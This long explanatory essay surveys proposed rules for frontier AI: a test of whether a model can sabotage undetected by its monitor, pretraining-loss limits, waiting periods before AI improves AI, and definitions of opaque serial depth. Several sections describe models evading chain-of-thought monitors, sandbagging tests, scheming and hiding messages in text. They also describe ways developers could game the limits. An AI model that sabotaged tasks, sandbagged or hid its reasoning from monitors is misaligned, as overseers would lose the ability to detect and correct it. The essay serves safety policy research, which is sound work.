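A model's design matters for safety because of what it lets the model do, so some researchers would rather write rules about what models can do. An outcome rule limits a measured property of a model, so AI agents searching for better successors could try any architecture or reward scheme as long as the resulting model stayed within the limit. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have made three proposals of this kind since August 2026.

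### Can the model get sabotage past its monitor?

Hubinger bases his proposal on the view that nearly all the harm from latent reasoning comes from making it easier for a model to hide sophisticated sabotage from monitors that read its chain of thought. He thinks the same about rewarding or penalising the chain of thought. Developers who favour these methods mostly answer that monitoring won't suffer. They argue that supervising a model's reasoning might encourage it to write down more of its thinking, and that better interpretability tools (tools for inspecting a model's internals) might let auditors read latent reasoning directly. Hubinger replies that if they are right, they should be able to show it in a test.

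He therefore proposed that developers use a model inside the company only if it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. In the test, the model works on an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful side task, and a monitor of similar capability watches. The monitor may use any interpretability technique that the developer uses in practice. The test measures whether the model could fool the monitor, regardless of whether it would choose to.

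Any design can pass. If a new architecture makes the chain of thought useless for monitoring but researchers learn to read the model's internal states well enough, the monitor will still catch the sabotage and the developer can go ahead. A developer whose model fails can improve its monitoring or undo the change that caused the failure. This makes the rule easier to accept than a fixed cap on capability. One participant in the August discussion had thought companies could never agree on a cap, but found Hubinger's version reasonable because the threshold moves as monitoring improves.

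The rule would also address some problems that a design restriction allows. A model may do more reasoning without writing it down just because it is bigger, or because its developer encouraged it to use fewer tokens. Another participant pointed out that Hubinger's rule would cap this unwritten reasoning or force monitoring to keep up. The rule would also work without anyone having to settle whether the loop or the training made Astra harder to monitor.

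Whether Astra would have passed also depends on which tests count. It might have passed OpenAI's hidden-task tests with a monitor that saw its actions. But monitoring worked poorly for sandbagging, so if the rule treated sandbagging as sabotage, OpenAI would probably have had to improve its monitoring before using Astra internally.

Sandbagging also undermines the test. A model passes if it fails to sabotage its work unnoticed, so a model that deliberately did badly would pass too. The developer has to be confident that the model was trying, and OpenAI probably could not have been confident of this with Astra.

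Hubinger thinks the trickiest question is how hard testers should push the model. Pushing too little would understate what it can do. Letting it practise against the monitor without limit would probably make the test too strict, because no ordinary training run offers that practice. He wants the pressure to match what the model would realistically meet in training. Honest teams could disagree about how much pressure that is, and a company that wants to use its model has a reason to choose the lower estimate. The rule would also need a limit on false alarms.

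The participant who expected developers to lose such fights once a model exists made two suggestions. The first was that companies adopt Hubinger's test and also promise not to train models that reason in latent space. Some people think latent reasoning makes a model more likely to scheme, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the test doesn't cover that risk. The second was that companies publish their monitorability results, with an outside body checking the methods, instead of promising to reach a particular score. They could then include tests that are too unreliable to serve as a pass mark, such as whether investigators notice a flaw that a red team has planted in a model.

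### Limits on pretraining loss

Hubinger's test needs a model that is ready to work, but developers can measure something cruder much earlier, during pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers run the model on text it has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. The model's surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The loss is the average surprise per token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

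Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict, and that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly when prediction improves. The measure also works the same way no matter how much of the development AI has automated. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing alignment to get worse. He therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought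 monitors, and then agree on the next limit.

A design restriction would let a developer keep making larger and better models of a vetted design, unless reviewers noticed that the models had outgrown the safety tools. A loss limit would stop that, and would also catch gains in efficiency, which a cap on training compute misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a reaction collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). But loss is a poor measure of how easy a model is to monitor. A looped transformer and an ordinary one with the same loss would be treated the same, even if the looped one could do far more without writing anything down.

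Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026, in Chinese) describes these drawbacks in detail.

Loss does not measure the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated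 tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A design restriction would address this risk better if it covered what the training rewards, though reviewers could still miss flaws in the environments they approve.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse. Suppose a developer mixed each of the model's predictions with random guessing, giving 90% of the weight to the model and spreading the other 10% evenly over all possible tokens. The loss would rise by up to about 0.1, five times the width of the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities. The developer could later remove the guessing and recover the full model.

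Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an even cruder example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. They expect that auditors would usually notice such blatant tricks. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, other cases would be hard to judge. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its loss. Enforcing this rule would therefore require inspectors who understood the model's design, even though one attraction of an outcome rule is that nobody has to inspect the design.

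Companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, one as 1,300 tokens and the other as 1,950, and each has a total loss of 1,300. The first has a loss per token of 1.0 and the second 0.67, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. Measuring loss per word on a shared set of texts would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble the texts.

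Larsen and colleagues worry more about what companies would do in the meantime. Companies would go on discovering better training methods, which they could apply all at once after lifting or breaking the limit. They could also keep improving their existing models through post-training, which Larsen and colleagues think might be enough to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and could build smarter successors despite the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the idea, because any delay gives people more time and companies could tighten a flawed standard later.

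Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, is more sceptical. He says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. A design restriction would have the same problem, because someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough to admit a new design.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His measure of evasion is close to Hubinger's test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking the effect on research by how much of the work AI performs. These measures cover much of what loss misses, but they are less precise. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, varied widely with how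 its staff analysed the benchmarks. Under a rule that stopped a company at twice the old pace, the choice of method could decide whether the company had to stop.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks his measures could work alongside a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants laws that slow development. One of his five principles for such laws is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models.

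Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between the two, he would require developers who train a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait.

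Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security teams may still use the new model during those two weeks (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors.

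During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model, so the developer loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Eli Lifland, who works at the project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months, and 14 days by about two weeks. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would hold up dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

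All these figures come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. But the delays fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said would greatly reduce the risk. A simpler calculation also gives a short delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach its critical point. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

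The waiting period does address a danger that would remain under a design restriction. Agents could improve models within vetted designs so quickly that nobody would understand one generation before the next arrived. A wait would also give outside testers more time than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra.

But the developer does not have to learn anything during the wait, and afterwards it can use the new model to work on any design, including one that hides its reasoning. Amodei's other principles would help with this, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models whose safeguards are no longer adequate for their capabilities. Lifland supports that power, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still so weak.

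A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's two-month estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every step. A company could also let a partly trained model do research before the wait begins. The easiest way around the rule would be to call capability research something else. Developing better ways to find flawed training environments, for example, is safety work, but it also makes the next model better at its tasks.

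Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced the same problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which drafts a definition for a cap on the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. They want the definition to hold up when companies relabel their work to evade it, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. If the line proves too hard to draw, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work. In Amodei's scheme, that would end the two-week head start that Anthropic's safety teams now have with each new model.

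## The case for leaving research on new designs open

An outcome rule lets developers choose any design but can still stop a finished model. Opponents of both outcome rules and restrictions on design would leave developers and their AI agents free to train new designs at any scale, while safety researchers study the results. Most arguments for this position come from people with other aims. Pachocki, who makes two of the main arguments, also wants mandatory safety standards and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

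### Safety tools that came out of capability research

Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training the first AI assistants. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. His other example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible because OpenAI was trying to make models solve harder problems. In mid-2023 a project called RLSlow convinced the company that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought, and Pachocki says it saw the potential for monitoring at the same time. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to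 avoid later pressure to train the text to look presentable.

Reasoning models came from a new training method, so a design restriction in 2023 would have held them back until safety tools worked on them. But the safety tool that suits them best could not exist until somebody had trained one. Small experiments might not have been enough. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and says that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power.

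The best reply is that a restriction would only have delayed these advances. Researchers first showed that learning from human feedback worked in 2017, in experiments with simulated robots and Atari games that were far below any likely threshold. Reasoning models are a harder case, but reviewers could have admitted them based on behavioural tests. Capability research is also now weakening monitoring, the tool it produced, as Pachocki's own account shows.

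Developers can also choose which capabilities to pursue. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz highlights Pachocki's remark that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but prioritises automating AI research. A company that can make that choice can also favour designs that are easier to oversee.

This disagreement is partly factual. If the safety-relevant effects of a new design usually show up in small models, restricting large ones does little harm to safety research. But how much risk to accept for the chance of a safety tool that nobody has thought of yet is a matter of judgement.

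### A rule built around imperfect tools

Another objection is that a restriction would protect today's monitoring from the wrong threat, since a developer could make its models harder to monitor without leaving a vetted design, by training a bigger one and letting it write less. Raschka calls looping a tiny tweak with the same effect on the chain of thought as a bigger model. OpenAI found a related trade-off in 2025. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and the smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run.

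A model's written reasoning has never been a full record of what it computes. A commenter on a LessWrong post about latent reasoning guessed that 99% of the computation never reaches the text. If most of the reasoning that matters for safety is in that unwritten part, researchers will have to learn to inspect models' internals anyway, and a rule that keeps the text readable protects a monitoring method they will soon have to replace.

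But chain-of-thought monitoring, though imperfect, is worth protecting if nothing better is ready. Pachocki hopes to combine it with monitors that have direct access to a model's internals, but OpenAI is still developing those monitors. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the participant who wanted a commitment on architecture argued that it would give interpretability researchers more time. The problem with model size is a good reason to add a test of results to a design restriction, as that participant also wanted, but a weaker reason to allow every design.

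### New designs that may be safer

A restriction could also hold back designs that are better for safety than today's. Ordinary transformers are hard to interpret partly because each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, the researchers removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

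Gao and colleagues could follow the whole mechanism for the quotation marks. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records which kind it is, and a later layer copies that record to the place where the string ends. In another task, the model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Very long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

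These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The researchers would like to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and look for the same mechanisms in larger ordinary models. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a sparse equivalent might take 3 × 10^25 or more, well above the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. Better algorithms would lower the figure, but a limit based only on operations could still block a weak model that researchers want to build for safety research.

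Other researchers build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck model routes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can understand, so an overseer can see which concepts contributed to a prediction and change them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model with more than a hundred thousand such concepts, and sets a goal of millions. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys related designs, including some that divide a model into separate modules.

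A design restriction need not exclude any of these. They should be among the easiest designs to vet because the inspection tool comes with the model, although reviewers would still have to check that the labels mean what they appear to mean. If research is left entirely open, developers have little commercial reason to adopt them. Looping is attractive because it saves computing power, whereas sparse weights multiply the computing power needed. A rule that admitted only designs overseers can inspect would give developers a reason to make such designs more efficient.

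A more ambitious idea is to train a model that has no goals to hide. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods give models goals nobody chose, because models first learn to imitate people and then earn rewards for the effects of their answers. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Before training, software would turn each claim in ordinary text into a record that a particular person made it, so the model would learn to explain what people say rather than copy it. Training would never depend on what happened after the model gave an answer. Separate code would handle any actions and hold back answers that the model predicted were too likely to cause harm.

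Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of fit, among randomly initialised predictors that fit the training objective equally well. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the model to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. They expect C to be small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences.

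Nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Bengio and colleagues also do not give a finished algorithm for turning claims into records. Their result does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

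Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that his approach "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". A restriction on architecture alone would therefore allow it, but one that also covered training methods would hold it back while developers kept using the reinforcement learning that Bengio considers dangerous. This is awkward for supporters of a restriction, whose best answer is that a design whose safety depends on two unmeasured numbers should have to pass small-scale tests first, even when its inventors' main concern is safety.

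Researchers on guaranteed safe AI want a proof of safety for each system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues require a model of how the system affects the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several ways to pursue this, such as turning part of what an AI has learned into code that a computer can prove correct. It notes that this works only for some knowledge. A physicist, for example, can write down how to steer a rocket but not how to recognise their own mother.

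This work does not necessarily depend on new model designs. David Dalrymple runs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because mainstream models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. It focused instead on tools for mathematical proof that those models could use. A proof about a piece of software holds regardless of the design of the model that wrote it, so a design restriction would not affect most of this work.

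### The argument that latent reasoning is acceptable

In *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, the LessWrong user "loops" defends latent reasoning, which many supporters of a restriction most want to stop. Loops argues that chains of thought will become unreadable anyway, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning. Latent thoughts look nothing like answers, so this training might affect them less. Each could also hold a complete thought in one list of numbers, which a good decoding tool might read more easily than a thought spread over many strange words.

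The author rates the main point as about 80% likely to be false. The author thinks the weakest step is the assumption that squeezing several ideas into one list of numbers makes them easier to interpret. A commenter objected that writing thoughts down at least forces a model to pass through states that people can understand, and that its reasoning could otherwise become too tangled to follow.

iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* add that a model might find it harder to fake latent thoughts, since it has no readable version to tidy up. They also describe a small test. The author took a model with about a billion weights that solves school mathematics problems in latent steps, and trained a second model to answer questions about those steps. Its answers were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it gave the final answer, 72, probably because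 every task used to train it had involved the final answer. Better training data is hard to make, because labelling a latent thought correctly requires someone who can already read it. The author still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

One failure on a tiny model is weak evidence about what better tools could do. Researchers can study whether latent reasoning can be decoded reliably by using small models that a restriction would allow. Until a decoder passes such tests, the case for training large latent-reasoning models depends on a tool that does not exist.

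### Who gains from a freeze

A list of vetted designs would favour the companies that already use them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of those companies, contrasts the few developers whose huge pretrained models dominate the market with newcomers such as Noeri. He quotes Noeri's plan to build systems that keep learning after release. Such a system would be hard to vet, because its weights would keep changing and a probe fitted to it one week might fail the next. Vetting would also burden small companies more. If testing a new design cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but triple the cost of a $10 million one.

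A threshold would exempt the smallest runs, and a public body could pay for tests and publish the results so that newcomers could use any vetted design. If Pachocki is right that algorithmic progress tends to go with computing power, large companies would keep an advantage under open research too. Once a rule is in force, outsiders could check whether it entrenches large companies by comparing wait times and approval rates for applicants of different sizes.

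A freeze would also leave new designs to anyone who refused to join it. Nanbeige has already released the weights of a looped model, and Raschka traces the idea to a published method called Mixture-of-Recursions, in which a learned router decides how many passes each token gets. A freeze could not keep that idea from outsiders. But how much they gain depends on how much better the restricted design is. A developer without looping could make up for the modest saving that the SMELT study estimated by spending a little more. If a design cut costs tenfold, developers would be under far more pressure to break the rule.

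### Stronger models for defence

Pachocki says defence is the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best available ones to secure critical infrastructure. He also expects defenders to need powerful AI against rogue agents and engineered pathogens. A restriction could make everyone less safe if attackers used a more capable new design that defenders were not allowed to train.

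Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Defenders need capable models, but they could get them by scaling up a vetted design, unless a new design is so much better that scaling cannot close the gap. A model that protects a power grid or a hospital network also needs wide access to it, which creates a new danger if nobody can tell what the model is planning. Some defences depend less on stronger AI. Dalrymple points to a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which showed a decade ago that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. He expects AI to make that work faster and cheaper.

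Tests can show how much better a model with a new design is at finding and fixing security flaws, and how often a monitor misses the model's misbehaviour. Two people who agreed on both results could still disagree about whether to use the model, because one might worry more about leaving a network undefended and the other about running an unmonitored model inside it.

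## Can a rule say in advance which designs are allowed?

A rule that restricts designs needs a definition that a reviewer can apply before a training run starts. "Latent reasoning" and "training against the chain of thought" may be too loose. One participant in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* doubted that anyone could turn them into binding rules and enforce them consistently. Another replied that architectures with unlimited serial depth, at least, have a precise mathematical definition. That definition is based on opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation with no readable intermediate text.

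### How to count depth

Layers have no fixed definition, so counting them doesn't give a consistent measure of a model's depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a measure from complexity theory. It treats a model's arithmetic as a circuit of small gates, each of which takes at most two numbers and produces one. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Most of a transformer's depth comes from sums like these, so it grows in proportion to the number of layers but only slowly with the width of each layer or the length of the text.

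Many circuits can compute the same thing, and the definition uses the shallowest one. Nobody can find that circuit for a large model, but any circuit that does the same computation gives an upper bound on the depth. A developer can therefore prove that a design complies by producing one circuit shallower than the limit. A giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any computation look shallow, so Redwood Research caps the circuit at 10^26 gates.

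Redwood Research published its version in September 2026 and expanded it in November. For a standard transformer it gives this approximation:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers the model carries for each token from layer to layer, the sequence length is how many tokens it can take in at once, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a sequence length of 1,048,576, the two logarithms are 13 and 20. Each layer therefore adds 52 + 20 + 17 = 89, and the whole model has a depth of 5,340. If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 10,680. If it takes 1,000 latent reasoning steps, each feeding its internal state into the next, the depth is 5.34 million. Writing 1,000 tokens of ordinary chain of thought leaves the depth at 5,340, because the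 count restarts at each readable token. No open model that reasons in text goes above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

These numbers depend heavily on how people count. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Redwood gets 1,954, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 by hand, and their automatic calculator gives 5,728. Redwood's figure is lower mainly because Redwood treats the steps that rescale a layer's numbers as running in parallel with other steps, so they add little to the longest path. Because of differences like this, Redwood wants companies to report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both counted the same way. Pachocki's "within a factor of two of GPT-4" is also a multiple, but outsiders cannot convert it to a number because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

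The calculator needs only the code for an architecture, not a trained model, and runs in seconds. An AI agent searching for better designs could run it on every candidate. But it handles only a limited set of operations. Somebody has to work out a formula by hand for each new one, so the most novel designs would need the most human work.

### What counts as readable

The count restarts at each readable output, so the result depends on which outputs qualify as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to users of the measure and suggest two ways to make it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the output alone, which requires a trained model. The other is to consider what training optimised the output to do, since pretraining on human writing makes a chain of thought readable.

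Redwood Research builds on the question about training, so that a reviewer can decide in advance. An output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce it by pretraining on material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The developer has not added outputs whose meaning comes from somewhere else, apart from markers with a fixed meaning, such as the end of a text.
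- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the output as a different kind of data.
- Training does not adjust the output as if it were one more set of internal numbers. Otherwise training could reshape it into whatever helps the next step, regardless of what the words mean.

These conditions exclude some designs that still write text. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) combined each written token with the top layer's full internal state and fed both back into the model. The resulting models matched ordinary transformers trained on twice as many tokens, and often wrote shorter reasoning. A rule that only required a chain of thought would allow this design. Redwood counts it as very deep, because a chain of internal states runs alongside the text for as long as the model writes.

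A developer could also try translating the internal state into a long block of English after each step, and then back into numbers. If the translation lost almost nothing, the model would still be reasoning in its internal state, with English as a code for it, even though every step passed through text. Redwood's condition about a different kind of data is meant to exclude this.

The two groups disagree about token superposition, in which a model passes on a weighted blend of several possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the blend readable, because it still consists of tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood considers it opaque, because pretraining did not include such blends. For 1,000 steps of the 60-layer model, the depth is 5,340 if the blend is readable and 5.34 million if it is opaque. A rule that limits depth would therefore also have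 to say who decides whether the blend is readable.

### Borderline designs

Applying Redwood Research's definition to variants of the 60-layer model gives very different depths:

| Variant | What carries information forward | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Text | 5,340 |
| Two loops, separate caches | Text | 10,680 |
| Loops with a shared cache | Text and late results from earlier tokens | Grows with every token |
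| Mamba or Kimi-K3 style | Text and a running internal summary | Moderately above 5,340 |
| Text diffusion, tokens only | Drafts of the whole text | About 5,340 |
| Text diffusion with internal numbers | Drafts and internal states | Grows with every revision |
| Test-time training | Text and altered weights | Grows with every update |
| Latent memory, one link a day for a year | Stored internal states | About 1.95 million |

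The shared cache matters because a limit on loops alone would not cover it. The paper by Geiping and colleagues describes a version in which an early pass on a new token can read results from late passes on previous tokens, so the chain runs through the whole response. Sharing a cache did not work for Nanbeige, but others may do better. A rule would have to be based on depth over a whole response, not per token.

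Mamba, an alternative to the standard transformer, keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. In an ordinary recurrent network, a million successive updates would be an extremely deep computation, but Mamba's updates have a simple mathematical form that lets a circuit combine them in pairs, as in a long sum, so a million of them take about 20 rounds. The Chinese open model Kimi-K3 uses a related mechanism with a shortcut that takes somewhat more computation. Redwood finds Kimi-K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

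Redwood acknowledges a flaw in the measure, which shows up in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a routine that rebalances a table of 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200, more than twice the depth of the 60-layer example. But the routine has no learned weights and handles too little information to hide any reasoning. If the measure allowed larger gates, the routine could count as a single step, but this would not work for a bigger table. Redwood hopes for a measure that gives less weight to chains involving little arithmetic, but has not worked one out. Until somebody does, a reviewer would have to grant exceptions.

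Text diffusion models draft a whole passage at once and revise it over several steps. If only tokens pass between drafts, both groups count the drafts as readable, but they need not reveal any reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft that reads "The answer is 8" followed by one that reads "The answer is 7". A monitor can see that the answer changed but not why. Redwood suspects that such models would be much harder to follow than ordinary chains of thought. It also considers limiting how much text a model may produce in one pass, since a sentence seems fine but 10,000 tokens does not.

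In test-time training, a model adjusts its own weights while working on a task. The new weights can carry information forward without any text, so Redwood counts these updates towards the model's depth. It does not count training between tasks, so a model that learned each night from its day's work would keep a low depth. Systems that keep learning after release, like those Noeri plans, could be counted or not, depending on when they update their weights. Redwood is open to exempting the simplest form of test-time training, in which the model just trains itself to predict the text it is reading, but not versions whose developers optimise the updates to help later in the task.

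Redwood also discusses exempting latent memories if the loop is very slow, such as one step a day or a week. That would bring the figure in the last row of the table back from 1.95 million to 5,340. The argument for the exemption is that a fast reasoning loop is more worrying than a slow one, but a model could still spend a year passing plans to itself in a form nobody can read.

Depth works least well for measuring communication between agents, because it reflects the length of a chain, not the number of agents working in parallel. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each run one pass, exchange internal states and run another. The depth only doubles, but 1,000 copies have worked together without writing anything down. Redwood suggests also tracking the total arithmetic that connected models do without readable text between them. This total rises quickly as ordinary models grow, so tracking it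 would mainly help catch very large jumps.

### Training methods need a separate rule

Ordinary training does not change a design's depth, even if the developer penalises long reasoning, rewards reasoning that looks harmless or lets the chain of thought decay into gibberish. Redwood Research deliberately accepts this because nobody can know before training how readable the chain of thought will be. It still advises companies to be cautious about training on the chain of thought.

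If OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, a depth limit would not have prevented it. The participant who praised the mathematical definition in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* put the chance that unlimited-depth architectures become a problem at perhaps 25%, though they could quickly become a much more dangerous one. The same person thought developers would definitely have to deal with chains of thought that become uninterpretable through scaling and training, a problem that is harder to define.

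If the definition also required clear English, developers would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look tidy, which could make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning. Redwood also considered requiring that a model work about as well when another system paraphrases its reasoning. Paraphrasing would destroy most codes hidden in the wording, but this test, too, can only be run on a trained model.

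A separate rule for training could begin by forbidding any reward that depends on the chain of thought, which a reviewer can check in the code. That would not be enough, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training against monitors that see only the outputs can still make the reasoning misleading. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. The paper reports two countermeasures that improved the balance between how well the reasoning can be monitored and how well the model performs its task. A rule could require them, but it would need updating as training methods changed.

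A developer's own decisions can also put pressure on the reasoning. Suppose a monitor flags a model's chain of thought, the developer adjusts the training data, and the two steps repeat until the flags stop. No reward depended on the chain of thought, but the developer has selected a model whose reasoning does not set off the monitor. AI agents could repeat this cycle far more often than people, and the code for the final run would contain no trace of it.

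A workable rule would therefore have to cover the whole research process as well as the final training run. Reviewers would need to know what the reward can depend on, including messages and actions, how strongly it penalises length, and how often the developer changed the training in response to a monitor. They would also need to know which models supplied training data. Redwood worries that a shallow model could learn to hide messages in its text by imitating a much deeper one. Even with this information, nobody could calculate how much pressure would reach the chain of thought, so the developer would have to measure monitorability at fixed points during training and stop if it fell too far below that of the vetted design. This requirement would be an outcome rule, with the usual disputes about testing, but it would apply before the model was finished.

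### Where to set a ceiling

For latent reasoning, the exact ceiling hardly matters. No open text-reasoning model exceeds 17,000 steps, while the example takes 5.34 million, more than 300 times as many. A ceiling of 100,000 would allow all those open models but limit the 60-layer model to 18 latent steps in a row.

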